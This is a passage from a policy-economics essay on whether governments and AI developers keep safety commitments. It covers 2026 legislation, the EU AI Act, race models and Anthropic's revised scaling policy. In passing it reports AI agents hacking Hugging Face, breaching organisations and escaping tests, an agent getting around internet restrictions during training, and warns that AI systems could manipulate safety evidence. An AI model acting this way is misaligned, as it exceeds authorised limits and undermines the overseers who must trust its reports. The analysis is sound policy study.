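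Members of Congress responded quickly, but mostly with steps that did not require anyone else's agreement. On 23 July, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported another House bill on 3 September, which would set security standards for AI agents. By 11 September, senators from both parties had demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

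A Senate subcommittee led by Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. According to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

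Soon afterwards, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack. People who knowingly ran an agent would also be liable if it recklessly caused damage. The bill extends an existing anti-hacking law, so it avoids some of the objections to rules written for one technology.

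Congress seems to have passed none of these bills by early December. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September relies largely on internal and external auditors. It is also voluntary, and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out at the hearing that a company could stop considering itself "morally bound".

The official steps that did produce binding law began before the breach. The governor signed California's two laws on auditors on 9 September, but legislators had been working on them since 2025. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the House draft of June also came before the breach. The incidents may have made these measures easier to support, but they cannot have prompted them.

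Even some of the later activity had other causes. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a Semafor report that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Semafor's sources said the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. A resignation can prompt lawmakers to act as much as a cyberattack can, perhaps because the person who resigned can explain the danger.

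These events fit the pattern in Le and colleagues' backtest, in which governments tended to adopt the measures that cost industry least. In their simulation, a strict licence law became likely only after an attack on a power grid. The Hugging Face breach was far less destructive, so it does not refute that guess, but it suggests that a serious incident without deaths is not enough to produce such a law.

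A lawsuit over the breach is also testing whether general law can restrain AI developers. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law on computer access. It is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for damages. According to Liu, OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

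The new Congress could take up the unfinished bills, but some resistance will come from its own members. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI rules, could also veto any bill that passed.

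## Whether governments can keep to the rules they set

A safety law that gets past the president still has to survive later political pressure. Colorado's broad AI law, for example, did not last. Lobbying is one cause of such reversals, but even a government that cares only about the public can have good reasons to break its commitments.

### Threats that lose their force

Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why a government may not keep to its own rules. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one for a government to announce, but the government will later want to abandon it even though its goals have not changed. For example, a government may announce that it will never pay for flood defences on a flood plain, to discourage people from building there. But once people have built houses, defending them is worth the money, and people build because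 they expect the government to do so.

A threat to block an unsafe AI model has the same weakness. Take the running example, with invented figures in billions of dollars a year, and suppose that a model with no safeguards does harm worth 72. Each unit of safety still prevents harm worth 12, so level 6 prevents all of it. The model is also worth W to the country in jobs, tax revenue and national advantage. The developer chooses its safety level first, and the government then decides whether to block the model. Blocking makes sense only if the remaining harm, 72 − 12s, is greater than W. The developer can therefore stop at

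s = (72 − W)/12.

| Value of the model to the country (W) | Safety level the threat can enforce |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 5 |
| 36 | 3 |
| 72 or more | 0 |

A government that could commit to its rules would insist on level 6 whatever the model was worth, and the developer would comply as long as the model earned it more than the $36 billion cost. Without that ability, the government loses leverage as the model becomes more useful, because its threat to ban the model becomes less believable. The threat is most believable before release, when no hospital or ministry depends on the model yet, which is an argument for testing early. Threatening a fine is also more believable than threatening a ban, because a fine brings in money and leaves the model in use.

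### The ratchet effect

Governments can also break their word by becoming stricter. Soviet factory managers often hid what their plants could produce, because a factory that beat its target got a higher one the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

A developer with cheap safeguards is in the same position. Under a plain standard of 4, it spends $16 billion a year. If it reveals its low costs, the regulator will want to raise the standard to 6, which would cost it $36 billion a year. Being honest would lose the developer $20 billion a year, so it would rather keep a cheap safeguard secret or describe it vaguely in its safety plan.

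Paying developers to be honest about their costs also becomes harder. Under the earlier menu, a low-cost developer earned a rent of $4 billion for admitting its low costs. Suppose the regulator uses that menu for one year and then acts on what it has learnt. After the first year, an honest low-cost developer would make no profit, because the regulator would pay only its true costs, while one that had posed as high-cost would make $9 billion a year at level 3.

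To get an honest answer, the regulator has to pay the developer for those lost profits in advance. If both years count equally, the total rent over two years is $13 billion, compared with $8 billion if the regulator could promise to keep the menu. Over five years it is $40 billion, which is enough to make a high-cost developer lie as well. It would claim to have low costs, collect $76 billion for the first year, spend $72 billion on reaching level 6, and leave the scheme with the remaining $4 billion.

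*Markets Versus Governments* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2006) describes an extreme version of this, which Kevin Roberts found in 1984. A benevolent government wants to tax able workers more heavily than less able ones, but it cannot see ability and cannot promise not to use what it learns. If the arrangement lasts long enough and people care enough about the future, everyone claims to be the least able type every year and works as little as possible.

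Some ratcheting is desirable, since the public should get more safety when safety turns out to be cheap. A compromise is to fix the standard for a set number of years, as regulators do with price caps for some utilities. Until the next review, the developer keeps its savings and the public accepts a standard that is too low. But the government still has to resist reopening the standard early.

### What keeps a politician to the rules

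*Political Economy of Mechanisms* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2008) drops the assumption that the government is benevolent. In its model, citizens work and produce goods each period. The politician in power then decides how much of the output citizens consume, how much to invest and how much to keep. No law limits what the politician takes. Citizens can only vote the politician out afterwards and appoint another, who is no better or worse.

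A politician who seizes everything enjoys it once and then loses office for good. To prevent this, citizens have to make office worth keeping. If Y is the total output, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are what the politician may keep in each period, and v measures how much the politician values a sum, the arrangement must satisfy

v(x₀) + δv(x₁) + δ²v(x₂) + … ≥ v(Y)

in every period. This is the sustainability constraint. The discount factor δ measures patience: at 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

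Suppose a politician values each dollar equally and could gain 20 once by breaking the rules, or receive the same reward x every period for keeping them. With a discount factor of δ, the rewards are worth x/(1 − δ) in total. If δ is 0.9, a reward of 2 per period is enough, because 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on adds up to 20. If δ is 0.5, the reward must be 10.

Higher output leaves more to steal, so citizens have to offer the politician larger rewards for not stealing. The best arrangement for citizens therefore begins with less work and output than would otherwise be ideal, much as if there were an extra tax on work. Whether this distortion lasts depends on how patient the politician is. A reward promised for the tenth year gives the politician a reason to behave in all the years before it, so paying late is efficient. If politicians are at least as patient as citizens, the promised rewards grow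 until they outweigh the temptation to steal, and the distortion fades, though the politician still collects the rewards. If politicians are less patient, late rewards are worth too little to them and the distortion never disappears. It also persists if citizens pay the same reward every period, however patient the politician is.

### Why people might still tell the truth

The 2006 paper adds private information. Citizens differ in ability, only they know how able they are, and a selfish government could exploit whatever they reveal. Acemoglu and colleagues still prove that the best arrangement can rely on honest reports for any government discount factor above zero.

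The proof depends on two features of the model. First, the government can seize all output at once, which tempts it more than any other way of cheating, and knowing about individuals would not let it take more. Second, citizens can respond to any betrayal by claiming to be unable to work, which leaves the government with nothing. Rewards large enough to prevent theft therefore prevent subtler abuses too, so people can report truthfully without fear. Roberts's workers lack this protection because their economy has a known last year, after which they can no longer punish anyone.

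In the 2006 version, citizens would hurt themselves by refusing to work, so they might forgive the government instead. The 2008 version avoids this weakness because voters lose nothing by replacing one politician with an identical one.

### From taxes to AI oversight

Both papers are about taxation and production, so applying them to AI oversight takes several further assumptions. Breaking a safety rule must bring politicians a one-off gain, such as faster growth before an election or help from a grateful developer. Politicians must also value staying in office. Voters must notice the breach, care enough to remove those responsible, and have an equally good replacement available.

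The running example shows how the distortion might look under these assumptions. Suppose a low-cost developer would pay a politician s², which is everything it saves by ignoring the standard for a year. Voters have a discount factor of 0.9 and choose the standards and rewards that leave them best off after subtracting the developer's costs and the politician's rewards. All amounts except the standards are in billions of dollars.

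| Year | Standard, patient politician (δ = 0.9) | Reward | Standard, impatient politician (δ = 0.5) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| 7 onwards | 6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 8.6 |

From year 7, a patient politician receives 3.6 a year for as long as the standard holds. These rewards are worth 36 in total, which equals the bribe available at level 6. In year 1 they are still six years away and worth only about 20, so they protect a standard of only 4.5.

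No developer would pay a politician $36 billion. If a developer could pass on only a hundredth of its savings to the politician, the first-year standard would be 5.94 and the distortion would hardly matter. Governments are more likely to relax AI rules for the sake of jobs, investment and a lead over China, and these gains can be large without anyone being corrupt.

The most doubtful assumption is that voters would punish a breach. Voters worry about AI, but they rank many other issues above it. If politicians who break a rule lose office only one time in ten, the reward needed to outweigh a gain of 20 from breaking it rises from 2 to about 10.5, even with a δ of 0.9. Politicians who may lose office anyway also act as if they were impatient. If a politician with the same δ has a 50% chance of losing office each period whether or not they break the rule, the reward has to be 11.

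Voters are even less likely to punish a government for the ratchet effect. In the 2006 model, a government that breaks its word takes from everyone. A regulator that breaks its promise to a rich AI company gives the public more safety at the company's expense, so the punishment would have to come from the company. It could move abroad or stop volunteering information, but it could also threaten to do so when a regulator was only enforcing the law.

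### The record of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a useful test because several of its deadlines have arrived. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, or a year later for systems built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, called the Act a "durable framework" when other parts of it came into force in August 2026, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

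The delay does not clearly show that the EU gave in to pressure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, and enforcing duties that companies did not know how to meet would have achieved little. But companies that prepared on time spent money that slower competitors saved, and they now have less reason to prepare early for the new dates. If many firms are unready in December 2027, the case for another delay will look just as strong.

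Other deadlines held, including the one for the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the ban took effect as planned on 2 December 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. This fits the pattern in Le and colleagues' backtest, since the ban is popular and costs most of the industry very little.

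The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). So far it has mainly requested information. Sources differ on whether its AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

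The Commission then toughened its language. In September, after AI agents had escaped from tests at several companies, it said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It is also building secure facilities to test models itself. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that it does once the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Courts may have to rule on that interpretation.

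The Commission questioned Anthropic and OpenAI in October, and on 6 November it asked them how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Punto Informatico describes the October questions as an investigation, but Virkkunen's later remarks suggest that no formal one had begun. She told journalists in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that investigations are also possible. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that the Commission had learnt of some incidents from the press, and that Virkkunen thinks the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

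By early December there were no reports that the Commission had fined an AI provider or restricted a model under these powers. Four months is too short to tell whether it is reluctant to act, because a careful regulator would also begin by collecting evidence. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, so it is willing to penalise large American companies. But a fine leaves the product available, whereas withdrawing an American model would hurt the European businesses that increasingly rely on such models, although few of the developers' profits and jobs are in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in late November to back full enforcement, so the groups evidently did not take it for granted.

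### When a different government takes over

A government can keep its own promises but cannot guarantee that its successor will. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) studies a case in which a good system comes under the control of people who would misuse it. The paper covers governments' use of AI in their own administration, such as deciding cases or drafting official letters, not their oversight of AI developers.

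Officials need clear criteria, standard checks and detailed records to use AI lawfully. These make obvious abuses easier to detect, but they also give a later government a stable boundary between what passes review and what gets flagged, which its officials can test until they find abuses that pass. An executive that wanted to turn a regulator against its opponents would once have had to persuade many officials to bend the rules, but with an AI system it could revise its decisions until the system approved them.

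In Peterson's formal model, a government adopts the system and its successor, who may be an autocrat, inherits it. Once checks are good enough to deter blatant violations, adding records and standardisation together can increase the danger, because this makes the boundary easier to learn. The system may also be hard to dismantle, because later democratic governments come to depend on it.

AI oversight could face a similar problem if an agency wrote its licensing tests in great detail. A later administration could find the requirements that its critics' companies struggled to meet and enforce only those, and each decision would still look proper. This goes beyond Peterson's model, but it is a reason to be careful about giving any agency a broad power to refuse licences. Vaguer tests would not solve the problem, because a hostile official could then refuse a licence without searching for an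 excuse.

### Binding a government to a rule that may be wrong

Governments can make their promises harder to break, but they then have more trouble correcting mistakes. In the previous section's example, each unit of safety prevents harm worth either 6 or 18. A government that binds itself to its first guess gets the $36 billion a year that the rough rule was worth. A government that doesn't bind itself can adjust the standard once it knows the risk, but developers will lobby the standard down to a/(1 + a) of its best level, where a is again the weight on public welfare.

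| Harm prevented by each unit | Bound to the first guess | Free, a = 1 | Free, a = 3 | Binding is better if a is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 18 | 36 | 33.75 | 42.2 | 1.2 |
| 0 or 24 | 36 | 54 | 67.5 | 0.4 |

The less a government knows at the start, the more susceptible to lobbying it must be for binding it to its rules to make sense. Experts disagree enormously about the size of the risk from AI, which counts against fixing detailed standards for decades.

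Callander favours an independent agency, which would keep some flexibility. The AI Office lacks this independence because it is part of the Commission, which also promotes European industry and proposed the Omnibus delays. Greater independence from politicians might make the threat to withdraw a model more credible, but it would also make a mistaken or captured agency harder to correct.

A supermajority requirement protects bad rules as firmly as good ones. Lawmakers could apply it in one direction only, letting a simple majority tighten a safety standard but requiring a 60% vote to relax it. That would suit people who think too little safety is the worst error. But if the first standard turned out to be uselessly strict, a minority could keep it in place.

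A treaty can help a government resist the temptation to weaken its rules to overtake a rival, because other governments can object. But treaties are slow to amend, so one that named a particular test or computing threshold could be out of date before every country had ratified it. Rules set through international institutions can also be weakened. A single EU member state cannot repeal the AI Act, but the EU's lawmakers together could still postpone its duties.

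Courts can make a government follow the law as it stands. Individuals and organisations may enforce the EU's new ban directly in court, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the Commission's willingness to act. But a court could not have stopped the Omnibus delays, because the legislature changed the law itself. Courts also help little when nobody can show that a missed safety test harmed them.

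Another approach is to make sure enough people want to keep the rule. Scheuer and Wolitzky, in *Capital Taxation Under Political Constraints*, treat a policy as credible only if it will retain enough political support. In one version of their model, the government subsidises middle-class savings while taxing those of the poor and the rich. This gives the middle class a reason to oppose a reform that would make everyone's consumption equal. An AI law could win similar support by giving companies that comply early a benefit, perhaps faster approval, that they would lose if lawmakers postponed the duties for everyone.

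Governments can also limit what a politician gains by breaking a rule, as Acemoglu and colleagues mention in passing. If the gain falls from 20 to 10, the reward needed at a δ of 0.9 falls from 2 to 1. In their comparison of governments and markets, tighter limits also strengthen the case for governments. For AI, a law could forbid ministers to exempt a single company, or require them to publish every waiver along with the test results behind it. Lawmakers could still change the standard for everyone, so this limit would do little damage if the first rule was wrong.

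## Whether developers can keep to their own safety commitments

A developer that keeps a promise to pause and fix a safeguard may lose ground to a rival that carries on. Investors add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years, and the company is preparing to list its shares, so it would struggle to justify a long pause to the investors paying for them.

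Customers dislike some safeguards as well. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, mentions in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that filters against dangerous requests annoy customers when they block harmless ones, and that some customers ask for exemptions.

### Why firms race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

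A simplified version with invented figures shows how this works. Each firm puts a share x of its resources into speed, and all the firms have the same resources. A firm's chance of winning is its share of everything the firms spend on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the winner's x. The winner earns $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. If n firms all choose the same x, each expects to make, in billions of dollars,

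100(1 − x)/n − 100x.

A firm that raises its x takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, but they bear part of the extra danger. No firm can gain by changing its own x when

x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Each firm expects ($ billion) | A firm that quits expects ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −25 |
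| 5 | 29% | −14 | −27 |

With four firms, each expects to lose money by racing but races anyway. Quitting would be worse because the other three would continue and a catastrophe would still hurt it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find, in their own model, that firms race at an expected loss once the market passes a critical size.

Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), their university's policy school, that this could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology. But an executive who privately thought the risk was tiny would also behave this way.

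In the paper, giving firms more money always speeds up the race, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, the extra money may let them spend more on safety as well as on speed.

### A selfish reason to want common rules

Suppose a law limits all three firms in the example to spending 10% of their resources on speed. Each then expects to make $20 billion instead of nothing. The firms could promise each other to keep to the same limit without a law, but a firm that secretly spent 19% would expect $25 billion, while the two that kept their promise would expect only $9 billion each. A firm that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to want an enforced rule, even one that also binds itself. This differs from the bootlegger's motive, which is to burden competitors.

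A firm can sometimes gain by promising to slow down alone, if it can prove that it will keep the promise. Suppose one of two firms binds itself to 10%. The other's best response is to drop from 20% to about 15%, because it no longer has to spend as much to keep up. The risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to 13%, and the firm that slowed down expects $22 billion instead of $20 billion. With three firms, the two rivals would only drop from 25% to 22% in response to the same promise, and the firm that made it would expect to lose $3 billion.

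*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the danger by 33 times as much as would justify the same delay under a common rule, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and fears losing the lead.

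| Who slows down | Research share of computing power | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at all three | 75% |
| One company | 0.06% at one, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% at all three | 6% |

The 75% risk from racing comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the rivalry so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The results are therefore illustrations, not estimates. If the risk from racing is 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

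### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was described by the company as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

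Karnofsky gives a more practical reason. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could reach that point within two years. He saw no way to build that protection in time without something close to a pause, possibly one lasting years.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because the company measured the danger itself and announcing such a result could force it to stop. In mechanism design terms, the pledge was not incentive compatible.

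Anthropic kept its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. According to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026), an April version made clear that the company remained free to pause. A later version let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

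Critics objected most to how Anthropic had presented the old pledge. In replies to Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, an online forum, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky answered that the policy had always allowed for revision. The critic replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Others said that people had chosen jobs because of the pledge, and that Anthropic's leaders had a financial interest in dropping it.

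Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse, and they think Anthropic's argument should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

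The old pledge had some effect while people believed in it. Karnofsky thinks it pushed Anthropic to build stronger defences against users who try to trick its models into helping with weapons. Building them required help from busy teams across the company, and a public standard gave those teams a reason to cooperate. A promise can therefore improve safety even if the company would abandon it under enough pressure, though probably less after the company has abandoned one.

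It is less clear that the world would have become more dangerous if Anthropic had paused alone, as the company feared. In Gan's model, a near-total halt by one company cuts the risk from 75% to 57%. However, Gan assumes that all three companies put the same share of computing power into safety. Anthropic's argument depends on it being more careful than the rivals that would overtake it, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

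Other developers have weakened their promises too. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety policies and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient reading that accepts a vague mention. On the strict reading, the accounts were also less likely to identify a change that weakened a commitment than one that strengthened it.

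An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu checked about a third of the entries individually. The study also covers only what companies wrote, not what they did. Still, it exposes a gap in SB 53, which requires a large developer to justify a material change to its plan but not to list everything that changed. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, so a duty to list changes would add little work.

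### A government that wanted fewer safeguards

Governments can also press a developer to loosen its limits. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* mentions as background that Anthropic was in a dispute with US defence officials over safeguards when it released version 3.0 of the policy. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

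Within days of the new policy, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued. Despite the dispute, Anthropic signed an accord with the president in September.

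Within the same week, Anthropic gave up one promise and kept another, even though keeping it hurt the company. Keeping the promise to pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers, while keeping the limits on military use mainly risked losing one group of customers. It is also easy to tell whether a company has given in to a demand like the department's, but people can argue for months about whether a safeguard is adequate.

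The dispute also makes the political misuse of a licensing power look less hypothetical.

### The pauses of 2026

Several months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, it and OpenAI did pause some of their work. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a release.

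| Company | What it held back | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training exercises for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
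| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got around internet restrictions during training |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests |

Each decision followed an incident or a bad test result, so none shows that a company would slow down just because risks were rising. But a sensible safety policy would also require a company to stop after such a warning. To distinguish commitment from damage control, we would need a case in which a company paused even though nobody outside would have noticed or complained if it had continued.

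The shelved release comes closest. The warning came from the company's own tests, and the reports mention no harm to outsiders. But senators from both parties were already demanding answers from OpenAI about the earlier breach, and another escape by one of its models would have been very damaging. The company may have shelved the release out of concern for safety, its reputation or both.

Most of the pauses were also short. In Gan's model, a two-week delay lowers a company's odds of beating a given rival by less than 4%, while a one-year delay lowers them by 60%. A company's willingness to accept a two-week delay is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a one-year delay. Shelving a finished model probably cost OpenAI more, since the model could have brought in revenue.

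The pauses show that a company can stop without a binding pledge, as Anthropic did six months after dropping its promise. But such a company can also resume whenever it chooses, and rivals who cannot predict when it will stop or resume have less reason to slow down in response.

### Rules for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This requirement would apply earlier than a pre-release test, so it could also prevent harm during development, such as that summer's breaches.

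Training rules are hard for outsiders to verify. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares six rules for slowing down a developer and describes what someone would have to check under several of them. If a developer must stop capability research but may continue safety research, an inspector has to confirm that the freed computing power goes to safety. If the developer may use only an older model to help with its research, the inspector has to know which model the researchers are using. If the developer must devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety, someone has to decide which work counts as safety work.

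The classification is difficult even for an honest company. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to customers. The same chips can do either kind of research, so measuring electricity use or counting chips would not show which kind a company is doing.

Another problem with safety cases is deciding what counts as a good argument. Anthropic admits in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that developers may disagree about what makes a risk assessment good. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind these assessments and could manipulate the evidence.

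The burden of proof may matter more than any test. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping with certain weapons. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that requires proof of safety would stop a developer in that position, while a rule that requires proof of danger would let it continue. Companies would therefore have good reason to lobby over the wording of the standard of proof, as they did when California legislators changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in SB 1047.

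A check halfway through a training run would face more resistance than one before the run begins. By the halfway point, the developer has paid for half of the run, so finishing costs less than starting again and would bring in just as much revenue. But before the run, the developer would know less about what the model can do.

### Inspectors inside the company

Letting outsiders work inside a company is one way to make training rules easier to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such embedded evaluators in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to accepting them whatever its rivals did, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with enough access could see which models the company's researchers use and how they divide the computing power.

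They could also make it easier for rivals to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose models become dangerous when their capabilities get too far ahead of safety research. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race, and if it is high, perpetual racing is impossible. At intermediate levels of risk, perpetual racing is possible but not inevitable. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its latest capabilities until release, because a firm that slows down cannot tell whether its rival has too.

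Trust matters in a similar way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which each firm may doubt whether the other is rational enough to stop. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes, but when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Embedded evaluators would still need protection from the company they examine. They would work beside its employees every day and might hope to be hired there, so they would face the same pressures that weaken other inspectors. They could only report what they see unless a law or contract gave them the power to stop a training run. If only the two companies that volunteered accept them, they would provide no information about the others.

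Bitter rivals can agree to inspections. *Who Can Say No?* notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But they did so under a treaty, and Amodei himself thinks the more ambitious kinds of global agreement on AI are unlikely. He also expects that the wish to stay ahead of China will limit how far companies in democracies can slow down.

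### Pledges to the White House

Developers had a mixed record on earlier voluntary pledges to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, for which 11 scored zero. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored badly.

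*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the design of developers' safety pledges, including those made to the White House, as failing on four of six criteria and strained on the other two. Its main criticism is that no institution can make a developer change, delay or withdraw a model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. A company that ignored a bad audit could therefore escape both punishment and public criticism.

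The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Audits could still lead companies to do more safety research. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would not fall further because the companies would respond to the extra safety by racing faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

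According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. That would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

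## Whether markets or governments are better placed to impose safety standards

Customers can refuse to buy an unsafe model, insurers can refuse to cover it, and the people it harms can sue. These market pressures don't require a new agency or a vote in Congress, so they might seem less exposed to lobbying than government rules and less easily broken than a company's promises.

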